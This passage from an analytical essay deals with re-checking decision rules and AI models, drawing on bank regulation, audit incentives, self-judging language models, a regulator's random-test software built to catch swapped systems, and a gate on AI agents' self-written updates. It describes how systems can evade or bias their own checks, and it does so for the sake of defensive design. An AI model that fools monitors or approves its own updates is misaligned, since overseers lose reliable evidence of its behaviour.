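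If outcomes arrive a time D after the decision, every fault lasts at least D, however often the rule is checked. This delay adds rLD to the yearly cost. The added term does not depend on T, so the best interval stays the same. For a model that predicts default within 12 months, the extra cost in the example would be $500,000 a year, far more than any choice of interval could save. A lender using such a model would gain more from tracking an earlier sign of trouble, such as missed payments in the first three months.

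The formula also assumes that faults arise at a constant rate, that each one causes a steady loss, and that the organisation repairs a fault as soon as it finds it. Losses may instead grow as fraudsters tell each other about a gap, and an L based on the first weeks would then make the interval too long. Faults can also cluster, because a pandemic or a new payment system can harm many rules in the same month. That is a good reason to check the rules immediately instead of waiting for the next scheduled date.

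### Combining a schedule with alarms and an end date

An organisation can use alarms to catch some faults early and scheduled checks to catch the rest. Suppose a monitor immediately detects 60% of the faults in the example. Scheduled checks then have to catch only 0.2 faults a year, so the best interval between them grows to 5.4 months, and the annual cost of scheduled checks and undetected faults falls from $141,000 to $89,000. The monitor is worth having if the checks it prompts cost less than the $52,000 it saves each year. That amount would pay for 2.6 checks.

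The monitor described earlier raised a false alarm in one normal month out of five, or about 2.4 times a year. Together with 0.3 real alarms a year, these would prompt 2.7 full checks, and the monitor would cost slightly more than it saved. A false alarm can still be useful, because the check may find a fault that the monitor had missed. But the organisation would do better to start with a cheaper investigation of the alarm's cause. If a $2,000 investigation could reliably dismiss the false alarms, the monitor would save about $41,000 a year.

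An end date is useful if people tend to skip scheduled checks. Suppose the organisation plans a check every 3.4 months, but each one has only a 50% chance of happening. Faults again last 3T/2 on average, and the yearly cost rises to about $247,000, even though the organisation pays for half as many checks. With reliable checks every 6.8 months, the average number of checks would be the same, but the yearly cost would be only $177,000. An end date that ensures every check happens could therefore save up to $106,000 a year, minus the cost of any time a good rule is out of use because its renewal is late.

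### US bank guidance with and without a yearly review

For 15 years, US regulators expected banks to combine a schedule with triggers. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, asked them to review each model "at least annually but more frequently if warranted". The review had to establish whether the model was working as intended and whether the existing validation was sufficient, so it could be much smaller than a full revalidation. Banks also had to consider whether changes in products, clients or market conditions required them to adjust or replace a model. The regulators considered validation an important check in good economic times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic. This supports using a schedule, because there may be few losses at such times to trigger a check.

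Under the guidance, banks were also supposed to compare forecasts with outcomes at intervals that match how far ahead the model predicts. However, approvals did not lapse automatically when a review was late, so a bank could keep using the model.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced this guidance with SR 26-2, which sets no interval. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the timing and frequency of validation vary with a model's purpose, its method, how often it changes and the limits of the data. The agencies still expect banks to monitor whether models perform as intended when products, clients or markets change. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to identify the model and monitor its performance and any conditions that could make it more important.

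The new guidance also covers fewer decision rules. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, and it excludes deterministic rule-based software only if no such theory underlies its design or use. It would therefore normally still cover a threshold on the score of a complex statistical fraud model, but probably not a hand-written rule to stop every payment above $1,000 to a new recipient. It also excludes generative AI, including language models, and agentic AI, although the agencies expect banks to determine suitable controls for them through their general risk management. The agencies consider the guidance most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

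Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance, for example by skipping a review. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to an unsafe or unsound practice.

#### The case for flexibility

The best interval differs from bank to bank. If an undetected fault cost $10,000 a year instead of $1 million, with everything else the same, the best interval would be about 34 months. Checks and losses from faults would then cost the bank about $14,100 a year in total, compared with $22,500 if it ran a full check every year.

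The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, described this kind of waste in October 2025. Earlier guidance had called it good practice to fully validate every model "at some fixed interval". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2025) explains that some people took this to mean every year. Small banks with simple operations carried out full annual validations, or hired their own modelling teams in case a supplier's model failed, without asking whether their risks justified it. The OCC clarified that it did not require annual validation from community banks, which it defines as banks with up to $30 billion in assets.

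Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* that supervisors had gradually applied the old guidance beyond its original purpose. She added that new technologies such as generative AI may need a different approach. Tests for a statistical model with a fixed list of inputs do not transfer easily to a language model that answers open questions.

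#### The case against it

A bank will choose the interval that is best for itself, which may be too long for everyone else. If the bank bears only a tenth of the loss and its customers bear the rest, the formula gives an interval of 10.7 months instead of 3.4. Their combined yearly cost then rises from $141,000 to $246,000. A bank may also underestimate r, because selective labels hide many of the faults that would have led it to raise its estimate.

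The OCC's complaint is about full validations, but the 2011 guidance asked for a yearly review. The agencies could have kept a short yearly review and clarified that it need not be a full validation, much as the OCC did for small banks in 2025. The burden on small banks supports that clarification better than it supports removing the yearly review for large banks. The consultancy Patomak notes in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* that banks may choose to keep their annual reviews, but the banks that most need an outside deadline may be the least likely to keep them.

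*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, agrees that the old framework did not fit language models but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. It notes that regulators wrote the 2011 guidance after banks had relied on models that underestimated how badly markets could fall together in the 2008 crisis. It also warns banks that examiners will still ask how they monitor and test AI agents, whatever the guidance leaves out.

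Some officials want stricter rules. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies on agentic AI. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because those policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

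When the agencies issued the new guidance, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for evaluating such systems, which OCC (2026) calls by the government's term "Super Intelligence". The framework has sections on performance monitoring and testing. The law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC recognises in the framework that validation at a single point in time may be insufficient for a system that gives varying answers, or whose behaviour changes when someone updates the model, the prompt or a supplier's component.

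This partly answers the objection that nothing had replaced the old framework, because examiners now have a list of things to consider. But as the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* points out, the new framework adds no requirements for banks. Neither document sets a deadline for re-checking a language model that a bank uses to flag payments.

### European, medical and hiring rules

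The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems include both an end date and a trigger for re-checking. If an outside body certifies a system, the certificate lasts at most four years, or five if the system is part of a product covered by certain other EU safety laws. The body can extend the certificate after a new assessment. However, most of the high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, are assessed by their own providers, so they have no certificate that could expire.

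A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change to the system that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects its compliance or intended purpose. A change in a locked rule's environment does not count, because nobody has modified the system. Providers must also monitor their systems in use, so they may discover such a change that way.

In the United States, a developer can ask the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. The plan describes the changes the developer expects to make, how it will test each one and how it will assess the effects. The developer can then make those changes without a new application. This eases the "update problem", because the developer can repair a model more quickly after a re-check finds a fault. But the device's authorisation has no general expiry date, so the plan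 does not ensure that anyone re-checks a model that stays the same.

New York City requires annual bias audits of AI tools used in employment decisions, a rule Brecker and colleagues cite. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. Legally, this works like an expiring approval, but nothing switches the tool off when the year ends. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues examined 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their software falls under it. The audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, so a tool could pass every year while becoming worse at identifying who would do the job well.

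AI developers have combined scheduled checks with triggers in their policies. Under an October 2024 version of its safety policy, Anthropic would reassess a model's dangerous capabilities after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements. Both conditions depended on progress in the models and in methods for using them, so a change in who used a model or what they asked it to do would not necessarily prompt a reassessment.

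### Automated tests at random times

Automation lowers c, the cost of a check, which makes more frequent checks worthwhile. If c in the example fell from $20,000 to $200, the best interval would shrink from 3.4 months to about ten days.

Elahi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Secure Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describe SFAIR, software that a regulator could use to repeat its approval tests automatically. The regulator keeps a copy of the approved system and a store of test inputs with known answers. At a random time, the software draws some of these inputs, hides the labels in their file names and sends them to both the system in use and the approved copy. It then compares the two on accuracy, fairness, speed and resistance to small disturbances. If the scores differ, the system in use has lost what the researchers call its operational qualification.

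SFAIR picks each test time at random from a window that begins at the previous test. This makes it harder for a company to put the approved system back just before a test and remove it afterwards. But if every moment in the window is equally likely, a fault lasts a third longer on average than it would with the same number of evenly spaced tests, because more faults fall into the long gaps. A regular schedule is therefore better when the owner has no reason to cheat.

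Elahi and colleagues tried the software on an open-source system that detects faces and classifies them by gender. In 500 tests of the unchanged system, its scores matched the copy's, averaging 79.8 out of 100. The researchers then retrained the system with 5% more images and switched off a separate identity check that would have stopped the test. In another 500 tests, the altered system averaged 90.1 and the copy 79.7, so the software detected the change.

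The altered system failed because it differed from the original, even though its score had improved. Some of the improvement may be misleading, since the extra training images came from the same public collection as the test images. Either way, a regulator would have good reason to investigate, because nobody had approved the new version.

This kind of test is useful for an instruction that runs on a provider's language model, because the provider can change the model without notice. It cannot detect a change in the environment around a locked rule. The system in use and the preserved copy would give the same answers to the same old inputs, so the bank's fraud rule would pass every test while missing most of the new fraud. To detect that, the regulator would have to keep adding recent cases with verified labels and compare the rule's score with a required standard instead of the copy's score.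 Those labels still cost as much as before, so automation reduces only part of c.

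## Who does the re-check: the system, its owner or an outsider

A re-check involves choosing cases, labelling them and judging the result. The software that applies the rule, the team that runs it or an outsider could do all of this. The word "external" can describe a check's data, labels or reviewer, so an external check may be less safe than it sounds. *Independent data* are cases that the rule did not select. *Blind labels* come from people or records with no access to the rule's decision. A *disinterested reviewer* gains nothing from renewing the approval.

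A check can use independent data without being independent in any other way. Suppose the bank's fraud team draws 1,000 random payments from those the rule let through after the new fraud arrived. The investigators can see each payment's low score as they judge it, and their manager gets a bonus if the rule stays in use. If they trust the low scores and accept half of the 12 frauds in the sample as honest, they record only six. The bank then estimates the rule's sensitivity at 58% instead of 41%, and the count stays below the alarm level of seven.

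In lending, labels can be blind because a lender's accounting system records whether a borrower repaid, regardless of the credit score. But only accepted applicants have such a record, and the team that built the model may also be the one reviewing it.

A bank could also hire a consultant for a fixed fee, with no prospect of further work. If the consultant receives only the flagged payments and the investigators' notes, they will see that precision has risen from 28.8% to 29.5%, and could honestly recommend renewing the rule even though it misses most of the fraud.

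### How a self-check repeats the error

When a system re-checks itself, it usually has none of the three kinds of independence. It works with data that its own decisions produced. For example, if a bank's software reviews only the payments it flagged, it cannot find the ones it should have flagged but missed.

A system that re-checks itself may repeat its mistakes, even with new data. Suppose an insurer's language model flags claims with inconsistent dates but misses 20% of them, for example because it reads "03/04" as 4 March when the claimant meant 3 April. A second reader who also missed 20%, but independently of the model, would reduce the misses to 4%. If the same model reads the claims again and misinterprets the same dates, the misses stay at 20%.

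A record of past approvals can make this worse if the system treats it as evidence. By Bayes' theorem, each passed check multiplies the odds that the rule works by

P(pass | the rule works) / P(pass | the rule has failed).

The bank's review of flagged payments is about as likely to give a pass after the new fraud arrives as before. The ratio is therefore close to 1, and 24 monthly approvals provide almost no evidence about the missed fraud. Mukundan and colleagues similarly point out that several indicators may agree because they share the same institutional bias, so their agreement alone does not show that any of them is right.

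### Language models that judge their own answers

Developers often use one language model to grade the answers of others, and sometimes its own. Many researchers have studied whether models favour their own answers, but this is hard to measure because a model that prefers its own answer may be right. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing the model's score for its own answer with an outside judgement of the answer's quality.

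Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of about equal quality. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 2,000 answers by 20 other models, and kept pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included one of its own answers and pairs written only by other models. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and counted a preference only if the model chose the same answer both times.

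LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, but when both answers came from other models, it chose a given answer 43% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19% and 42%, a bias against its own answers. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Stronger models were not reliably fairer. Asking the markedly biased models to compare answers on five separate criteria reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

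These results depend on the two scoring models correctly identifying equally good answers. On deliberately difficult pairs, their classifications matched those of human experts about 80% of the time. *UDA* (2025) also found biases in both directions, from −38% to +90% relative to other judges on one set of questions.

When a language model acting as judge prefers its own answers, the preference may have little to do with who wrote them. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took cases where the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than its rival and replaced that answer with another model's bad answer to the same question. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B rated its own wrong answers 62% likely, on average, to be the better of the two. It rated other models' wrong answers about 43% likely, so most of the error remained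 after the swap.

Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, though the share may differ for newer models, since most of those tested date from 2024 or earlier. The judges were mostly unreliable on questions they could not answer, regardless of who wrote the answers. In a re-check, a model is therefore likely to be worst at checking the cases it got wrong. Replacing it with another model helps only if the new one can handle those cases.

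Hiding the author's name does not guarantee a blind judgement either. *UDA* reports that large models favoured their own answers when the answers were anonymous, and did so less when they saw the real names. The models may recognise their own style. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites earlier work linking how well a model recognises its own text to how strongly it prefers that text.

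### What insiders do better

The people who run a rule know things that an outsider would take weeks to learn. They may remember that a new payment system went live in March, or that an empty field means a failed data transfer. They can also start right away, whereas an outsider may first need a contract, training and permission to see customers' records.

Insiders are usually cheaper too, but a cheap check can cost more overall if it misses faults. In the earlier cost example, using $20,000 checks with a 50% chance of finding a fault cost at least $245,000 a year in total. An outsider who always found the fault would be the better choice at any price below $60,000 per check.

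The bank's own team can do most of the re-check while an outsider repeats a random part of it. The best-known experiment on auditors' incentives worked this way.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with a high potential for pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm, which measured the factory's pollution in three seasons and reported to the state regulator. On paper, the regulator recertified auditors every two years and could ban those who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

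These safeguards appeared to have failed, judging by the price of audits. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 to carry out at a textile factory, the most common type. So some auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to new rules for two years, while the rest kept the old system. The new rules had four parts:

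- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, known as back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

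Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table compares the colleges' readings with the auditors' reports. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just below the limit, auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, back-checks | 19% | 14% |
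| Excess of readings within the limit, auditors over back-checks, all pollutants | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of dust readings as within the limit, but 59% of the readings taken in back-checks exceeded it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported 18 percentage points fewer compliant readings at factories under the new rules, so the change cannot have come from better auditors choosing the new system. Comparing these firms' errors, as measured by back-checks, supports the same conclusion, but less certainly because there were fewer readings.

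About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for much of this difference, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which had the strongest reason to cut pollution because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

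Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so their experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but it began at the same time for every factory under the new rules.

#### What carries over to decision rules

The auditors under the old system were outsiders, but they depended on the factories for their next contract. A bank that picks and pays its own reviewer creates the same dependence, even if the reviewer works for another company. The bank could instead let a regulator or an industry body assign reviewers and pay them from a common fund. The fee has to cover the labelling, or the reviewer will be tempted to skip it.

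Back-checks would also work for the bank, but they need more cases when errors are rare. In Gujarat, more than a quarter of readings under the old system were falsely compliant, so five random back-checks would have had about an 80% chance of finding at least one. In the bank's example, investigators accepted six frauds among 1,000 payments. If an outsider relabelled a random 200 of the payments, the chance of finding at least one of the six would be 74%. After two such months, it would be 93%.

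The bank also can't always repeat the measurement. A factory's pollution is usually still there ten days later, but a customer may have forgotten a small payment, and a loan may take a year to default. Better incentives mainly help when reviewers know the truth or could find out, so they don't help a reviewer who misreads a date.

A locked rule cannot respond to an honest report as Gujarat's factories did when they cut pollution, so its owner has to change or withdraw it. The factory owners had a reason to act because the regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity. An honest re-check of a bank's rule will achieve little if the bank can ignore the result.

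### A gate for updates that AI agents write themselves

Some AI agents now propose changes to their own instructions, memory or tools. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes letting the agent suggest such changes but not decide whether to keep them. If the same agent proposes, tests and approves a change using overlapping evidence, it can confirm its own mistakes.

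The protocol has five steps:

1. The developer freezes the proposed update, so the agent cannot adjust it during the test.
2. An evaluator compares the update with the current version on fresh cases that nobody used to create it.
3. The update must improve at least one main goal by a margin set in advance. It must also stay within set limits on every protected ability, compared with a fixed reference version.
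4. The update must pass mandatory checks, such as limits on data access, which a high score cannot offset.
5. The agent runs the update on a small share of its work, and the developer adopts it only if this trial succeeds.

The fixed reference prevents a gradual decline. If each of ten updates lowered an ability's score by two points, each loss might look tolerable, but the total would be 20 points. A developer who replaces the reference must first test the new one against the old. The developer can then add up the losses tolerated at each replacement to see how far the ability may have fallen since the beginning.

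#### The statistical guarantee

The evaluator may be a language model that overrates an update. The protocol therefore uses a second sample, on which a more trusted reference procedure, such as a panel of human experts, also scores the cases. With scores between 0 and 1, the cautious estimate of the improvement is

L = d − √(2 ln(1/a) / n) − w − √(8 ln(1/b) / m).

Here d is the evaluator's average estimate of the improvement on n fresh cases, and w is the average amount by which the evaluator overstates the improvement on the m cases in the second sample. The two square roots allow for chance, with error probabilities a and b. The update passes on a main goal only if L reaches the required margin.

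An agent that can propose updates indefinitely would eventually get a bad one through by luck. The allowed error probability for the j-th test therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/j², which keeps the sum over all tests below a chosen total, such as 5%. With a 5% total, the gate has at least a 95% chance of never accepting an update that breaks the statistical requirements, if the assumptions hold. These include independent cases, two samples that represent the same population, and a reference procedure that measures the right thing.

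#### What the simulations found

Lonkar tested the gate in simulations, not on a real agent. Each of the 3,000 campaigns had ten updates, about half of them harmful. A harmful update lowered the true score by 0.10, and the pass mark was an improvement of 0.05. When the evaluator overrated updates by 0.25, harmful ones appeared to improve the score by 0.15. A gate without the correction accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 campaigns, while the corrected gate accepted none. When the evaluator overrated updates by only 0.10, neither gate accepted any harmful updates.

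The correction made the gate less likely to accept updates. With 5,000 cases in each sample, the gate accepted between 53% and 76% of the good updates, depending on the evaluator's bias, but it accepted all of them when each sample had 20,000 cases.

It also failed when the second sample was unrepresentative. In another simulation, the evaluator overrated updates by 0.25 in the main test but by only 0.05 in the second sample. Even after the correction, harmful updates appeared to improve the score by 0.10, and the gate accepted at least one of them in each of the 3,000 campaigns.

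Another weakness is the number of cases required. For each measure, the first test needs 16,913 cases for the evaluator and 67,651 for the second sample to reliably pass an update that beats the pass mark by 0.10. By the same cautious formula, about 4,200 cases would be enough if the reference procedure scored the update directly. The second sample would therefore save expert labels only with a less cautious formula, which could use close agreement between the evaluator and the experts to reduce the number of cases.

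Lonkar warns that "fresh audit data do not guarantee evaluator correctness". The guarantee is only as reliable as the reference procedure. If the bank's reference labels count every payment without a complaint as honest, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Lonkar prefers automatic tests with a definite right answer, or human experts who do not know which version they are judging.

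The protocol provides independent data and encourages blind labels, but it does not require a reviewer with no stake in the result. Separate teams or programs at the same company could propose, test and approve an update. The protocol also keeps the current version when the evidence is unclear. That is sensible when an update is risky, but it would by default leave a locked rule in place after it had stopped working. Re-attestation must instead require evidence that the current rule still works.

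### What a re-attestation should contain

Mukundan and colleagues propose a document called a Validity Case, in which an institution states the claim behind its decisions, the evidence for it and the uses that the evidence permits. If the evidence fails, the institution may have to narrow the use, collect more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider decisions it has already made. A re-attestation can do the same for a locked rule if it records:

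- the population and period it covers
- how the reviewers drew the sample, including each case's chance of selection
- who labelled the cases and whether they could see the rule's decision
- the pass marks, with the date on which someone fixed them
- the results for each important subgroup
- the decision and the date on which it expires

The bank has to choose the pass mark and the sample size together. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that the rule's sensitivity is at least 60%. In a random sample of 1,000 payments that the rule let through, the bank could then accept at most one fraud, and even a rule with the original sensitivity of 80% would fail 61% of the time. With 3,000 payments sampled over three months, the bank could accept up to nine frauds, and a rule that still had 80% sensitivity would pass about 90% of the time. The bank therefore chooses the larger sample and sets the pass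 mark at nine frauds.

Suppose the new fraud then arrives, all of it at one type of online shop. The table compares what the bank's usual review and a full re-attestation would record after the first month.

| | Usual review | Full re-attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Flagged payments | All 100,000 payments |
| Sample | All 2,780 flagged payments | The same, plus 1,000 random payments from the rest |
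| Labels | Investigators see the score | Investigators do not see the score or the rule's decision |
| Pass mark | None | At most nine frauds in 3,000 random payments |
| Result | Precision of 29.5%, slightly up | 12 frauds in the first 1,000; sensitivity about 41% |
| Subgroups | None | 10 frauds in 20 payments to these shops, 2 in the other 980 |
| Decision | Renewed for a year | Withdrawn for these shops; renewed for two months elsewhere |

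The 12 frauds already exceed the limit for all three months, so the bank can act without waiting for the other 2,000 payments. The subgroup results show where the rule fails, but two frauds in the other 980 payments are too few to show that it still works everywhere else. The remaining approval therefore lasts only two months, until the bank has a larger sample. For the shops, the bank needs a fallback that it has already tested.

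The bank should list the subgroups in advance, because anyone who examines enough groups afterwards will find one that looks bad by chance. A small group can also look safe by chance. If the 20 payments to these shops had contained no fraud, the true share of fraud could still have been as high as 14%.

Blind labelling takes some organisation, because an investigator who phones a customer will soon hear whether the bank stopped the payment. One employee could make the call and remove any mention of this from the notes, and another could then decide whether the payment was fraudulent. This takes longer, so the bank might do it only for the random sample and an equal number of flagged payments, mixed together.

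The bank's own team can collect the records and do most of the labelling. An outsider should draw the random sample, so that the team cannot leave out awkward cases, and should also relabel 200 of the payments. Whoever signs the re-attestation must know enough to question the results and have the authority to refuse renewal, which is roughly what US bank guidance calls "effective challenge".

Even this procedure can miss some frauds. If a criminal opens a card account in an invented name and answers the investigator's call, both the bank's team and the outsider may label the payment legitimate. To find such cases, the bank needs a different kind of evidence, such as a check of whether the cardholder exists.

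## What to do when a rule fails, and when to leave it alone

When a re-check shows that a rule has become inaccurate, its owner can move the threshold, recalibrate the scores, retrain the model, restrict the rule to some cases, suspend it or retire it. These options run roughly from the smallest change to the largest, and each works for only some kinds of shift. Sometimes the rule needs no change. If a hospital's new analyser reads slightly high, an engineer can convert the readings back to the old scale and leave the risk model unchanged.

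### Moving the threshold or correcting the scores

When fraud fell by half, the bank's scores became too high, and a payment that scored about 18.3% had a true risk of only 10%. The bank can correct for this by raising the threshold to 18.3%. Suppose 940 of the 2,390 flagged payments score between 10% and 18.3%, and 70 of those 940 are fraudulent.

| | Threshold of 10% | Threshold of 18.3% |
|---|---|---|
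| Payments flagged | 2,390 | 1,450 |
| Frauds caught | 400 | 330 |
| False alarms | 1,990 | 1,120 |
| Precision | 16.7% | 22.8% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 66% |
| Cost of errors | 2,890 | 2,650 |

The bank lets 70 more frauds through, at a cost of 630 units, and avoids 870 false alarms. Errors cost 8% less in total, but a committee that looked only at sensitivity would reject the correction because sensitivity is lower.

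Before raising the threshold, the bank has to know that prevalence is what changed. Precision also fell when fraud moved to other payments, and no threshold can fix that. A random sample of 1,000 payments that the rule let through would help tell the two cases apart. It would contain about one fraud if prevalence had halved and about five if the fraud had moved.

*Recalibration* changes the scores instead of the threshold. A common form uses the log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

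new log odds = a + b × old log odds.

For the halved fraud, a = ln 0.4975, or about −0.70, and b = 1. The bank then keeps its 10% threshold and flags the same 1,450 payments. Recalibration is the better choice when people read the scores themselves, as when a surgeon discusses ADNEX's estimate with a patient. A value of b below 1 corrects scores that are too extreme. With a = −0.6 and b = 0.8, a score of 50% becomes 35%, and 2% becomes 2.4%. The bank estimates only two numbers, so recalibration needs far fewer labels than a new model would. But the payments stay in the same order as long as b is positive, so this kind of recalibration cannot fix a bad ranking.

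### Larger repairs

Retraining fits the relation between inputs and labels again, so it can repair a rule after fraud has changed. The new training data must include payments that the old rule let through, or the next version may miss the same frauds. Collecting these payments takes time. In the earlier example, a random audit of 1,000 payments a month finds only about ten of the new frauds. If these frauds resemble honest payments in every recorded respect, retraining will not help until the bank records something new about each payment.

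Even when the inputs are informative, retraining may restore only part of the lost performance. In Lee's supply-chain study, where some tasks lost more than 70 percentage points of coverage, retraining recovered about 19 points. The gain came from a single training run and was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

While the bank prepares a new version of the rule, it can restrict the old one to payments for which it still works. This suits a fault in a group of payments that the bank can identify and has enough labels for. It also suits covariate shift, where there is no new relation to learn. For example, when foreign payments doubled, the bank could have kept the rule for domestic payments and built another, with better inputs, for foreign ones.

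Suspending the rule makes sense when its flags do more harm than good. Compared with having no rule, the bank saves nine units on each fraud it catches and loses one on each false alarm. The rule is therefore worth running as long as

9 × frauds caught > false alarms,

which means as long as precision stays above 10%. The bank can check this using only the flagged payments. After the fraud moved, the rule still saved 4,500 − 2,280 = 2,220 units a month, so suspending it without a replacement would have been a mistake. If the bank has a fallback, it should compare the rule with that instead.

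*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) mentions a hospital sepsis model that its users temporarily switched off after its alerts rose by 43% early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Retirement, by contrast, is permanent, and suits a rule whose task has disappeared or that has a better replacement.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) stresses that people need to understand why a model has deteriorated before they can deal with the problem. The table matches causes to repairs.

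| What changed | Smallest repair likely to work |
|---|---|
| How someone measures or records an input | Convert the input back |
| Prevalence | Move the threshold or adjust a |
| The cost of a miss or a false alarm | Move the threshold |
| More cases of a kind the rule handles badly | Restrict the rule and build another for those cases |
| The relation between inputs and labels | Retrain, and restrict the rule in the meantime |
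| New bad cases that look harmless in every input | Record new inputs, then retrain |

### When prevention makes a good rule look wrong

A re-check can also find a fault that does not exist, because successful treatment can make an accurate rule look wrong. If a hospital retrains its model on outcomes altered by treatment, the next version will count the patients who were saved as never having been in danger. This can happen even when every patient's outcome is on record, so the problem is separate from selective labels.

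Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, explain how the error arises. The first version of a score estimates risk when nobody is using the score, but the second estimates risk when doctors already act on the first. Suppose the first version shows that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, and doctors take patients off it. If analysts then fit a new score to the patients' earlier prescriptions and later admissions, the drug will look safer than it is. Vaccination can similarly make influenza look harmless, and a careless analyst might conclude that people no longer need the vaccine.

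The harm can repeat indefinitely. Suppose patients with a certain profile have a 40% risk of an emergency without treatment and 10% with it, and doctors treat everyone who scores at least 20%. The first version of the model scores these patients at 40%, so doctors treat them, and 10% have an emergency. The second version scores them at 10%, so doctors stop treating them, and 40% have an emergency. The third version scores them at 40% again. Each version fits its own training data, but the patients go without treatment every other period.

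If doctors respond more gradually, the score can settle. Suppose they treat patients in proportion to the score z, and this reduces the risk to 0.4 × (1 − z). Successive versions then give scores of 40%, 24%, 30.4% and 27.8%, and approach 28.6%, where the score is perfectly calibrated because it equals the risk it leads to. But patients are worse off than under the first version, which prompted more treatment and kept their risk at 24%.

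Liley and colleagues prove that, when risk responds smoothly to the score, successive versions of the score can settle on a stable value only if, near that value, a one-point rise in the score lowers the observed risk by less than one point. They also construct a case in which a better method of fitting the score gives worse predictions once doctors act on the score. A hospital might then reject the better method because of the old score's effect on the data.

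### Keeping a group outside the rule

One remedy is a *held-out group*, a random set of people for whom nobody calculates the score. Doctors give them the best care available without it, and analysts fit the next version of the score to their outcomes. Patients who received a score but no treatment cannot replace this group, because the score influenced who went untreated.

The people in the group lose the benefit of the score, so the group should be no larger than necessary. Suppose being held out costs k per person, and the errors of a score fitted to n people cost a/n for each of the N people in the population. The total cost is about

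kn + aN/n,

which is smallest when n = √(aN/k). A population four times as large therefore needs a held-out group only twice as large.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, estimate the best size of holdout set for ASPRE, a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition with high blood pressure. They assume 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new version of the score every five years. Of the 400,000 women in each period, they estimate that 10,271, or 2.6%, should be held out (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438). A second estimation method gave 13,313, with almost the same expected number of pre-eclampsia cases, about 8,170.

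Their figures imply that going without the score would cause roughly 15 to 35 extra cases among the held-out women. The score would prevent about 600 to 1,200 cases in the whole population. These numbers are uncertain, partly because the researchers had to use synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with more patients.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that going without a held-out group is often unethical, since errors in an outdated or badly retrained score affect everyone. They prove that, for a large enough population, having a held-out group does less total harm than never updating or retraining on altered outcomes. The proof assumes that risks drift appreciably and that a more accurate score leads to better outcomes. If risks have hardly drifted, holding people out harms them for little benefit.

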